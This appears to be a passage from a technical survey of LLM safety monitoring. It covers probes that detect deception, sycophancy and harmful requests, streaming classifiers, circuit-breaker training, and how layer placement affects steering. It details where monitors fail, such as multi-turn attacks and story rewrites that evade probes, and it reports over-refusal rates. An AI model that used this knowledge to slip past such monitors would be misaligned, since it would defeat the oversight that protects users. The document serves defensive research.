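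A probe succeeds if the information is present in any form it can detect, while steering requires later layers to respond to the direction of the push.

For example, an activation might have two coordinates, a and b, that are both higher when an answer is deceptive. If b is less noisy but later layers use only a, a trained probe puts most of its weight on b. Pushing the activation along the probe's weights then mostly changes b, which barely affects the output. The difference in means contains both coordinates, so pushing along it also changes a, which does affect the output.

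This would explain why steering with probe weights at a single layer failed for Bigelow and colleagues. They chose that layer because the probes for every property they studied performed close to their best there.

Bajwa and Poesio found the same division for deception and high stakes. Logistic regression, which trains the weights to separate the classes, gave the best probe on new data overall, but pushing along the difference in means changed the model's answers more. On the dataset where the honest and deceptive answers were identical, pushing along the logistic-regression direction moved the model's judgement slightly the wrong way.

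For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. The difference in means at the last token detected sycophancy best on new data, while the direction from a probe with learned token weights steered the model's answers best. The replies differed mainly in their final words, so averaging over the whole reply weakened the contrast. Since Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token difference in means, the reversal may come from the choice of tokens rather than from the behaviour.

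Information can also be present in a form that the output layer can't use directly. Billa trained a small nonlinear network that recovered the correct answer to geography prompts from Gemma-2-2B's activations every time. The model's output matrix ranked that answer first for only 28% of the prompts, even at the layer where it did best. For arithmetic and sequences, the gap between the two methods was about 22 percentage points, compared with 72 for geography.

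### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe gives each token t a score z_t, and a monitor must combine these scores into one decision for the whole text. In two example sequences of ten tokens, the background score is −2. The fifth token of the first sequence scores 6, while tokens 4 to 7 of the second each score 1. The monitor flags a text when the combined score exceeds 0.5.

| Rule | Formula | One spike of 6 | Four scores of 1 |
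|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | z_T | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | (1/T) Σ z_t | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Maximum | max z_t | 6 | 1 |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ w_t z_t, with w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s) | 5.98 | 0.79 |
| Attention | Σ a_t z_t, with a_t = exp(m_t) / Σ exp(m_s) | depends on m | depends on m |
| Four-token window | max over t of (z_t + z_{t−1} + z_{t−2} + z_{t−3}) / 4 | 0 | 1 |

The maximum flags both sequences, the mean flags neither, and the window flags only the second. A lone spike often comes from an alarming word in a harmless sentence, while a run of raised scores is more likely to reflect the content of a passage. The window would still miss a harmful request that raises the score on only one token.

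The softmax rule behaves much like the maximum here. An attention probe learns a second score, m_t, that sets how much each token counts, so it can give little weight to an alarming word, or a lot to an informative word whose first score is modest.

A monitor that runs during generation can replace the window with an exponential moving average, which CLABS also uses to track its errors. The average stores only one number and gives each new score a weight of γ. If it has settled at −2 and γ is 0.5, the spike lifts it to 2 and the run lifts it to 0.81, so both sequences trigger the alarm. With γ at 0.1, the averages reach only −1.2 and −0.97, and neither sequence triggers it. A large γ therefore allows isolated spikes to trigger the alarm, while a small γ requires either a lower threshold or more sustained evidence.

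If the run of four tokens is in a text of 100 tokens instead of ten, the mean falls to −1.88 and the softmax-weighted score to −0.63, while the maximum and the window score remain at 1. But a longer text has more chances to raise a false alarm under those two rules. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of raising one, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 59% of the time.

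The best rule also depends on where the evidence appears in the text. On Bajwa and Poesio's real conversations, the three probes that used every token detected high stakes with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the two last-token probes. For sycophancy in arithmetic, a difference-in-means probe scored 0.88 on the last token and 0.80 on the mean over tokens, because the answer comes at the end of the reply.

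### Learning from labels for whole exchanges

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a streaming probe at Anthropic to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads both the user's prompt and the model's answer while the model is writing. The method has four steps:

1. At each token, join the activations from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and compute a score z_t = w·ψ_t + b.
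2. Average the last 16 scores to get z̄_t.
3. During training, calculate the prediction error at each token and give the most weight to tokens where z̄_t is high.
4. During use, replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average and raise an alarm as soon as it crosses the threshold.

The third step addresses the problem that each training exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to describe a weapon. An ordinary loss trains the probe to score the shared opening high in one exchange and low in the other, which pushes it towards a probability of 50% in both.

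Cunningham and colleagues instead use this loss, where y is the label and σ turns a score into a probability:

loss = Σ w_t · error(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

τ is set to 1, so if the opening scores −3 and the later passage scores 3, a token in the passage has e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of a token in the opening. The probe can therefore leave the opening's score low with almost no increase in loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the loss on the highest-scoring passage, which is useful because a single false alarm can interrupt the whole answer.

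One test of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 used about 7,000 exchanges from people who tried to get harmful information out of the model. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging and the weighted loss each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

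Reading fewer layers also let more attacks through. Combining layers thus removes the need to find a single best one, which steering can't do as easily. The 1.4% figure may be somewhat too low, because the test counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the answer. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

### Prompts of almost a million tokens

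In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read from one layer in the middle of the model. Most were trained on short prompts and tested on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, where the harmful request appeared somewhere in a large amount of code.

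| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, maximum for each head | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

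These results match the arithmetic in the small example. The mean and the attention probe miss a short request in a very long text, while the maximum detects it but raises many false alarms. The moving average used a γ of 0.5, which gave most of the weight to the last few tokens, so it behaved much like a maximum.

The windowed probe was the one Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests. A small network transforms each activation, and ten attention heads assign values and weights to the tokens. The probe takes the weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

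score = max over windows of (Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j)

v_j is a token's value and a_j is its attention weight. An informative token can dominate its window without having to outweigh hundreds of thousands of other tokens.

Training an attention probe on long prompts worked as well as changing how the scores are combined, but took 22 times as much compute. How the scores are combined mattered much more than random variation between training runs. In typical runs, the best design lowered the weighted test error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while choosing the best of 100 runs typically lowered it by only 0.3 percentage points.

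No design was best on every test. The selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The simple moving average missed 5.4% and 14.2%, respectively, but flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 1.4%, because the models, the kinds of harm and the false alarms tolerated differ.

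### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, compared both designs on the same models and data. Their concern was that streaming probes still react to isolated technical terms. They keep the 16-token windows of Constitutional Classifiers++ but train on the average of the K highest window scores, with K set to 8:

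z_seq = (1/K) Σ z̄_t over the K highest windows

They also penalize wide variation in the scores of suspicious windows, but only in harmless exchanges. In harmful exchanges, a request and its answer can be far apart, so uneven scores may be legitimate evidence of harm.

The table shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The measure is log-space AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lowest ones:

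| Training method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in windows, from the Gemini study | 56.5% | 70.1% |
| Softmax-weighted loss, from Constitutional Classifiers++ | 65.4% | 78.9% |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| Eight highest windows with the penalty | 82.2% | 81.7% |

In biology, the last method had a slightly higher AUROC than the softmax-weighted loss, at 98.2% against 97.4%. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the paper reports a 35.55% gain in detected harmful exchanges.

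Much of the advantage over the Gemini design comes from one test set. When the harmless examples were ordinary chats, the two methods scored 96.0% and 93.4%. On biological conversations, where harmful and harmless exchanges use the same vocabulary, they scored 68.3% and 19.6%. The penalty's 0.7-point gain in chemistry is well within the variation between runs. The settings that He and colleagues used also scored best on the test sets, so tuning may account for part of the lead.

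Their explanation that several windows must jointly support an alarm is also weaker than it sounds. A new window starts at every token, so a single spike falls into 16 overlapping windows and can fill all eight places. In the ten-token example, averaging the four highest windows leaves the spike's score at 0 and lowers the run's score from 1 to 0.25, so the gap narrows rather than widens. The rule favours long passages over short ones, but non-overlapping windows would better test whether separate pieces of evidence matter.

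Technical words remained a problem. Every probe did worse on 448 innocent prompts that mentioned dangerous biological agents in settings such as crossword clues and translations. Most probes also flagged players' requests for advice on a computer game about spreading a virus.

He and colleagues also tested probes that read what each layer's attention or MLP adds to the residual stream, instead of the stream itself. In chemistry, MLP outputs raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points over the residual stream in three models. In biology, attention outputs were best in two models and MLP outputs in the third. The residual stream is the running sum of these outputs, so a probe that reads every layer has access to much of the same information. Training may find the useful weights more easily when the contributions are separate.

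### Scores over a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, which gives a monitor time to collect evidence. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes on the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

A probe on the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0% across the models and four kinds of training data. Averaging activations over the text gave 91.3%, and keeping the maximum of each internal feature gave 92.5%. The last-token probe's score was unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

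Part of this gap comes from the training data. When the researchers trained the probes on the models' own reasoning, the last-token average rose to 85.5%, compared with 96.0% for the maximum. The other training texts ended differently from real reasoning, so their last token had a different role. This helps reconcile the result with that of Ri and colleagues, whose probe predicted refusals well from one fixed position, the first thinking token.

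Chrabąszcz and colleagues then recorded the score at every token and treated the sequence as a curve. At each token, they computed a new score from the highest value each internal feature had reached so far. This score can still fall, because some features count against harm. A second classifier received summary statistics of the curve, including its average, slope, peaks and final value.

The second classifier helped most where the single reading was poor. In 34 of 112 combinations of model, training set and test set, the single reading had an AUROC below 70%, and in these cases the trajectory added an average of 21.7 points. Single readings that were already good left little room for improvement. On one standard test of harmful answers, scores for five models rose from 92.8–96.0% to 94.8–96.8%.

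The largest gains partly reflect how badly the single reading failed. On the Aegis data set, the single reading for a Gemma model had an AUROC of 30.7%. An AUROC below 50% means the probe ranks the examples backwards, so reversing its scores would have given 69.3%. A trajectory classifier reached 80.2% after training on a different data set, where the probe ranked the examples the right way round, so the curve contained information beyond the reversed score. One trained on Aegis reached 93.3%, but it could have learned the reversal from its training labels. For harmfulness, the most useful features were simple, such as the final score and its ratio to the highest score. A fairer baseline would give a second classifier only the final, average and highest scores.

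Trajectories also helped little in the cases that most need an internal monitor, where the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, or the reverse. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the single reading and the trajectory each detected about 40% of the harmful answers in these cases, though the sample was too small to show a difference.

How long a monitor should wait depends on what it predicts. The trajectory classifier came close to its best accuracy at predicting math errors after about 5% of the reasoning, but its accuracy at predicting harmful answers kept improving as the reasoning went on. A monitor for harmful answers therefore benefits from reading to the end of the reasoning, and it can still stop the answer before the user sees it.

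## Where circuit breakers act

Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model so that harmful text disrupts the activations needed to continue it. The method has no separate detector, whereas a monitor has to detect harm before the system can change the answer. Developers still have to choose layers and tokens, but they do so when they design the training.

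### Training a model to break off

The method needs two sets of examples. The harmful set contains dangerous requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, which had already learned to refuse, the retain set also contains refusals.

Training then repeats these steps:

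1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Add adapters to a second copy, which are small trainable matrices that adjust the output of its frozen weights.
2. Run both copies on a harmful example and compare their activations at the chosen layers: rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h_new, h_original)).
3. Run both copies on a retain example and measure how far apart the activations are: retain loss = ‖h_new − h_original‖.
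4. Adjust the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). The rerouting loss is 1 if the new activation is also (3, 4), 0.6 if it is (5, 0), and 0 if it is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the original. Without the ReLU, training would keep changing the new activation until it pointed in the opposite direction.

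The loss is also 0 at (8, −6), which is twice as long, because the cosine does not depend on length. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a huge range of directions is perpendicular to the original, and the loss is 0 for all of them. The loss does not steer the activation towards a refusal, which helps explain why these models often produce gibberish when the breaker trips. Zou and colleagues mention a refusal direction and the end-of-text token as possible targets, but left both for future work.

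The weights of the two losses change over the course of training. At step t of T, they are:

rerouting weight = α(1 − t/2T)

retain weight = α·t/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weights were 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. The second weight is for the retain loss, which isn't needed at the start because the two copies are still the same.

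The choice of examples also affects what the breaker learns. Llama-3 normally refuses harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer doesn't resemble its usual behavior. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers without the requests, which lowered the average attack success rate over six test settings from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

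Training to reroute harmful activations towards a fixed random direction failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B, it gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality (7.1 against 7.5 out of 10).

### The layers and tokens in the original method

Zou and colleagues used one placement for their two text models and another for a model that also accepts images:

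| Model | Layers where the loss applies | Layers with adapters | Tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | 10 and 20 | 0 to 20 | user and assistant text |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 16 | 14 to 16 | everything after the image |

Both text models have 32 layers, so the loss applies at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.63. The layers after layer 20 keep their original weights, so when the breaker trips, they receive activations quite unlike those they were trained on.

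The paper doesn't compare this placement with any other. Its ablations vary the loss and the training data, but not the layers or tokens. Zou and colleagues say they chose the training settings using attacks from a validation set and included the user's text to make the model more robust, but they give no figures for the alternatives. The results can therefore show that layers 10 and 20 work, but not that they work better than, say, 8 and 16.

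Results from the image model suggest that the method doesn't always need adapters across two thirds of the network. With adapters in only three layers, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 91.0% to 14.3% when the images were adversarial, and from 77.4% to 2.3% when they were not. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by half a point or less. The data and attacks differed from those for the text models, so the two placements can't be compared directly.

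### The original results

The attack success rates below are averages over ten test settings, one of which used plain harmful requests:

| Measure | Mistral-7B | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
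| Refusals of ordinary chats | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Rerouting was less effective in some settings than on average, with attack success rates as high as 23.3% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama-3. It still did much better than adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist examples of attacks. An adversarially trained Mistral had an average attack success rate of 31.7%, scored 6.00 on MT-Bench and refused 10.6% of ordinary chats.

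Rerouting also reduced harmful actions. After the training, the share of requested harmful function calls that Llama-3 made fell from 58% to 8%. However, models trained on harmful examples from one narrow category, such as cybercrime, were less well protected against other kinds of harm than models trained on a broad category. Later evaluations found that the original tests had overestimated the method's robustness.

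### When the breaker trips

The test in which Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer also shows when the circuit breaker takes effect. For each layer and token, they plotted the lengths of the two models' activations and the cosine similarity between them. The plots cover three openings, two on both text models and one on Mistral alone.

In four of the five cases, the activations diverged while the model was still reading the supplied words. In the fifth, where one word of the opening had an unusual spelling, Mistral began generating before the breaker tripped. The cosines then fell only slightly, but the activation vectors in the later layers became much longer. Zou and colleagues describe this late response as common under attack, with the model starting a harmful answer and switching to gibberish before it outputs anything dangerous.

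The breaker can therefore act at any point in the answer, because the same altered weights process every token. The disruption presumably grows as the text more closely resembles the harmful training examples. This makes the breaker less dependent on how the answer begins than ordinary safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens. But if the breaker acts late, the model has already produced some of the answer, and five plots are too few to show how much it usually produces first.

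The plots also help separate the effect of the loss from that of the adapters. The activations barely changed at layer 5, which had adapters but no loss, and began to diverge at layer 10, the first layer with the loss. Moving the loss to a later layer would probably make the disruption start later in the network, even with the adapters left in place.

The circuit breaker's effect is easier to detect at layer 20 than at layer 10. For one of the openings, activation norms grew much larger at layer 20 but not at layer 10. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect such changes and replacing the gibberish with a message saying that the request is considered harmful.

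### A breaker made from a probe

The variant that leaves the weights unchanged uses a probe as the breaker. Zou and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish the harmful set from the retain set using the activations of each answer token, taken from layer 16 in Mistral and the last layer in Llama-3.

They tested a linear probe and a small neural network with two hidden layers. To make the comparison fair, they set each probe's threshold so that it refused about as many ordinary chats as the rerouted model. These are the average attack success rates over five settings:

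| Safeguard | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own safety training | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The neural-network probe performed almost as well as rerouting on Mistral and beat it in two of the five settings. But the attackers didn't know about the probe and didn't try to evade it, so its results are probably too favourable. On the other hand, the probes were simple. Each read a single layer, with no comparison of layers, and one high-scoring token was enough to stop an answer. Anthropic's later streaming probes read every layer and average scores over neighbouring tokens.

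The probe also has a practical advantage, since a user whose harmless question sets it off sees a refusal instead of nonsense.

### Blocks of safety-relevant layers

Later researchers have compared placements directly, though for a different kind of training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce over-refusal by fine-tuning only a block of "safety-relevant" layers on 500 examples. The method takes the updates from harmless prompts that sound dangerous and removes the components that align with the main directions of updates from harmful prompts. It also trains the model to separate the two kinds of prompt at the last layer.

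To find the block, they run the original model on harmful and clearly harmless prompts and record the activation at the last token. At each layer ℓ, they compute a gap:

g(ℓ) = (similarity within the harmless group + similarity within the harmful group)/2 − similarity between the groups

Similarity here is the average cosine between pairs of prompts. The chosen block covers about a third of the network and sits where the gap grows fastest. Because the increases from layer to layer add up, this is the block where the gap increases most from the first layer to the last. If the gap were 0.05 at layer 12 and 0.45 at layer 22, the average growth would be 0.04 per layer. A layer where the groups are already far apart but no longer separating adds little.

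For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this rule selected layers 12 to 22. The table shows how often the model answered harmless prompts that it might mistake for harmful ones, averaged over five test sets:

| Layers trained | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% |
| 13 only | 73.6% |
| 1 to 11 | 81.3% |
| 12 to 22 | 90.9% |
| 14 to 24 | 80.9% |
| 23 to 32 | 76.6% |
| All | 90.9% |

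Chen and colleagues tested layer 13 because harmful prompts looked distinct from dangerous-sounding ones there, and layers 14 to 24 because the two groups increasingly overlapped after layer 13. Neither choice worked as well as the selected block. Training every layer gave the same average as the block and marginally higher safety scores (99.4% against 98.6% on the larger safety test), but the block requires training only about a third as many parameters.

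Layers 12–22 and 14–24 share nine of their eleven layers, yet their results differ by a suspiciously large 10 percentage points, and the later block does no better than layers 1 to 11. Layers 12 and 13 might be unusually important, but the table gives one result for each placement, so some of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs. Trying blocks that start at layers 10, 11 and 13, with several random seeds each, would show whether the results really change so sharply with placement. Training one layer instead of eleven also leaves far fewer parameters to adjust, so the poor single-layer result doesn't show that layer 13 is a bad location.

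These experiments can't show where to place a circuit breaker, because Chen and colleagues taught the model to answer more harmless prompts, while rerouting teaches it to break off harmful answers. Nobody in this line of research has yet run the equivalent test for rerouting, with the same harmful set and the same number of trainable parameters at each placement.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) locates safety layers by the damage fine-tuning does to them. For each layer, it divides how far fine-tuning moves the activations on harmful prompts by how far it moves them on harmless ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this ratio peaked at 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19. After fine-tuning, a probe still detected harmful requests with 0.98 accuracy, but the performance of a probe for the decision to refuse or comply collapsed.

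A model can thus represent a request as harmful without refusing it. This may be a reason to use rerouting, which ties the disruption to harmful content and doesn't depend on the model deciding to refuse. But further fine-tuning could also damage a circuit breaker, and the study didn't test one.

### Training at random layers and tokens

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, avoid choosing a fixed placement. Their method, DeepRefusal, disrupts the model's refusal mechanism during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. At randomly chosen layers and tokens, it removes the part of the activation that lies along a refusal direction r of length 1:

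h′ = h − Q·M·(r·h)·r

The edit applies only where Q and M are both 1. Q is 1 if the layer is selected, M is 1 if the token is selected at that layer, and each is 1 with probability p. With the recommended p of 0.5, the edit affects about a quarter of layer-token combinations. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to refuse.

More disruption involves a trade-off because it increases over-refusal. On Llama-3-8B, over-refusal on borderline prompts rose from 20.0% with no edits to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% when the edits covered every layer and token. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families, but it did not always outperform rerouting. In one setting on Mistral, 73.5% of attacks succeeded against DeepRefusal, compared with 15.4% against the circuit breaker. The experiments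 don't isolate the benefit of random placement, because raising p changes both the number of edits and where they fall.

### Over-refusal and garbled answers

The original figure of 6.2% for over-refusal came from 500 ordinary chats, few of which would sound dangerous. Xie and colleagues used 200 harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them:

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
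|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 39.5% | 51.0% | 33.0% | 20.0% |
| Circuit breaker | 16.5% | 17.0% | 27.0% | 16.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 29.0% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 30.5% |

On every model, circuit breakers led to fewer refusals of these prompts than refusal training did. The table has no figures for the unmodified models, so it doesn't show how much over-refusal circuit breakers added. Half of the prompts came from XSTest, which Zou and colleagues had used in their retain set. If the circuit breakers in this comparison were trained on the same prompts, their refusal rates are too low.

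Xie and colleagues say the rates are low because the breaker tends to produce something other than a refusal. That explanation doesn't fit their scoring rules, which count gibberish as a refusal.

Garbled output is common when the breaker trips. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found repeated tokens or malformed text in 14.5% of answers to plain illegal requests, 24.5% to 39.0% of answers to five sets of adversarial prompts, and 100% of answers to a sixth. A garbled answer may be as safe as a refusal, but it doesn't explain the failure, so it would look like a fault in the system to someone whose harmless question tripped the breaker.

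Yang and colleagues argue that such losses are unavoidable when the boundary between harmful and harmless activations is nonlinear. Their theorem states that any edit that makes activations independent of harmfulness distorts them more than replacing every activation with the average, unless the edit gives every activation the same value. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records harmfulness and another, independent of it, records the topic. Setting only the first to its average removes the information about harm and preserves the topic, so it distorts the activations less than setting both to their averages. The proof wrongly assumes that an edited activation that is independent of the harmfulness label must be constant once the label is known.

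Harmfulness may still be hard to separate from useful information in a real model, but only experiments can establish that. The rerouting loss explains the gibberish more directly, because it doesn't specify what the model should produce instead.

### What became of the method

Several successors keep the rerouting and try to reduce its side effects. *X-Boundary* (2025) moves the activations of harmful prompts further from those of harmless borderline prompts to reduce over-refusal. On a reasoning model, it turns dangerous passages of the thinking into gibberish. A set of rules then detects the gibberish, stops the thinking and substitutes a refusal. This resembles the two-part system that Zou and colleagues proposed, but uses rules instead of a probe.

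Yang and colleagues combined rerouting with training data in which the model lists the harmful concepts in a request before deciding how to respond. Adding this data to rerouting lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 7.8% to 7.0% and raised the average score on maths and coding tests from 44.1% to 45.0%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the attack success rate only from 6.6% to 6.4%. Most of the protection evidently came from the rerouting. When they combined their data with a different way of editing activations, the attack success rate was 10.4% on Llama and 16.9% on Qwen, so rerouting was the stronger defence in these tests, although it produced garbled answers.

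By 2026, rerouting had become a standard baseline for newer defences. *JPU* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) both include it among the representation-based methods they compare against. The second paper found that its models needed longer training than the original paper had suggested, and used 500 steps instead of 150. It kept the loss at layers 10 and 20 and the adapters in layers 0 to 20.

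## Do the findings carry over from one model to another?

Anyone who reuses layers 10 and 20 for a circuit breaker in a new model assumes that placements carry over between models. Many people who steer models assume something similar, because a full search can take more than a hundred runs for each behaviour, while following advice such as "steer near the middle" requires no search.

### A test for a principle

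A stable principle would be a rule that someone fixes in advance, that picks a good setting on a model it was not derived from, and that beats a simple default there. "Steer at 0.6 of the depth" could be such a rule, and so could "steer where the two classes separate fastest". If s(ℓ) is the score from steering the new model at layer ℓ, two numbers matter:

gain over the default = s(layer from the rule) − s(default layer)

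loss against a search = s(best layer) − s(layer from the rule)

A rule that carries over should outperform the default and come close to the best layer on most new models. The default must get the same number of steered runs as the rule. The best layer must be scored on inputs that weren't used to select it, because otherwise luck can raise its score and make the rule's loss look larger than it is.

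A pattern that holds only on average is weaker evidence of transfer than one that holds in every model. Suppose the best layers for steering in four models lie at relative depths of 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75. The average is 0.525, which isn't the best depth in any of them. Steering at 0.525 succeeds in all four models if vectors work anywhere within 0.25 of the best depth, but fails in all four if they work only within 0.05. A list of best layers therefore can't show whether a rule transfers unless we also know how far from the best layer steering still works.

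A setting found by search is an even weaker guide to other models, because it reflects only the model and task used in the search.

No layer selector has been shown to work across models, since none reliably beat randomly chosen middle layers. A deeper overwrite worked better in all 11 models tested, which is unusually consistent, but this result concerns one special task and doesn't show which layer to use.

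### Depths in published work

Two recent papers show how researchers often choose the depth at which to intervene. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. They added the vector about two thirds of the way through every model, citing earlier work for this choice. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, steered agents with vectors built from past attempts at similar tasks. They used layers 17 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-8B but layers 46 to 48 of 62 in MiniCPM3-4B, and describe both ranges as middle-to-late.

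| Work | Model | Behaviour | Relative depth | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Multiple-choice traits | 0.41 | Swept |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Multiple-choice traits | 0.53 | Swept |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | 0.34–0.47 | Swept in blocks |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | High stakes, sycophancy | 0.19–0.31 | Swept in blocks |
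| Sinii and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 0.50–0.57 | Swept, with a vector trained at each layer |
| Billa | Gemma-2-2B | Choice of the next word | About 0.9 | Swept |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Off-topic features | 0.41 | Compared with a deeper layer |
| Jalal-Kamali | Llama-3.3-70B | Clarifying questions | 0.50 | Inferred from probe accuracy |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 32-layer cybersecurity model | Calmness | 0.66 | Assumed, then swept |
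| Zou and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Circuit breaking | 0.31 and 0.63 | Tuned, without published comparisons |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Seven models | Reporting an added vector | 0.66–0.68 | Copied |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Agent tasks | 0.47–0.53 | Stated without a reason |
| Zhao and colleagues | MiniCPM3-4B | Agent tasks | 0.74–0.77 | Stated without a reason |

The depths that researchers found through sweeps range from 0.19 to about 0.9, which is wider than the range of depths they copied or assumed. Some of the field's agreement on middle layers therefore comes from researchers adopting that choice without running a sweep. But the sweeps cover different behaviours and methods, so their spread doesn't prove that the models themselves differ.

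*Steering Awareness* steers seven models at two thirds of their depth, but these are not seven independent pieces of evidence for that placement. All seven placements rest on the same earlier claim, so if that claim is wrong, they share the error. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) likewise steers at "a chosen mid-transformer layer". Counting papers that steer in the middle would measure how popular the convention is, not how well it works.

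Fonseca Rivera and Africa did later retrain two of their models with the vector at other depths. The table shows how often each model reported a vector that was there:

| Depth | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 35% |
| 67% | 95% | 88% |
| 83% | 100% | 77% |

Two thirds depth worked for both Gemma and Llama, while half depth worked only for Gemma. At 25% depth, Gemma also reported a vector every time there was none. These results don't directly support the copied default, because the test measures whether a model can notice a vector, not whether the vector changes its behaviour. The Llama figures are also unstable. At two thirds depth, the model detected 88% of vectors here but only 43.3% in the main experiment, a difference almost as large as the one between depths.

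### Evidence for stability

The main evidence for a stable best layer comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that it stayed consistent across datasets within the same model, so one sweep could serve many behaviours. Their datasets all used multiple-choice questions, so the shared layer may partly reflect how a model handles that format. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* later reported that the best layer differed between tasks in the same model, though many of those vectors barely worked. The variation between questions that Gadgil and colleagues found is compatible with Tan and colleagues' result, because the average effect can peak at the same layer in every dataset even if the best layer varies between individual questions.

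*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a study of how models treat answers supplied from outside, provides better evidence for relative depth. Suppose a model has to compute 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. If the model adopts 137, information must travel from the tokens of the reported number to the position where the model writes its answer. To locate this transfer, Kawada and Kellis ran the model with a different reported number, copied the activation from one of the two positions into the original run, and measured how much the answer shifted. The reported number's position had more influence until 79% of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Qwen3-8B, after which the answer position had more.

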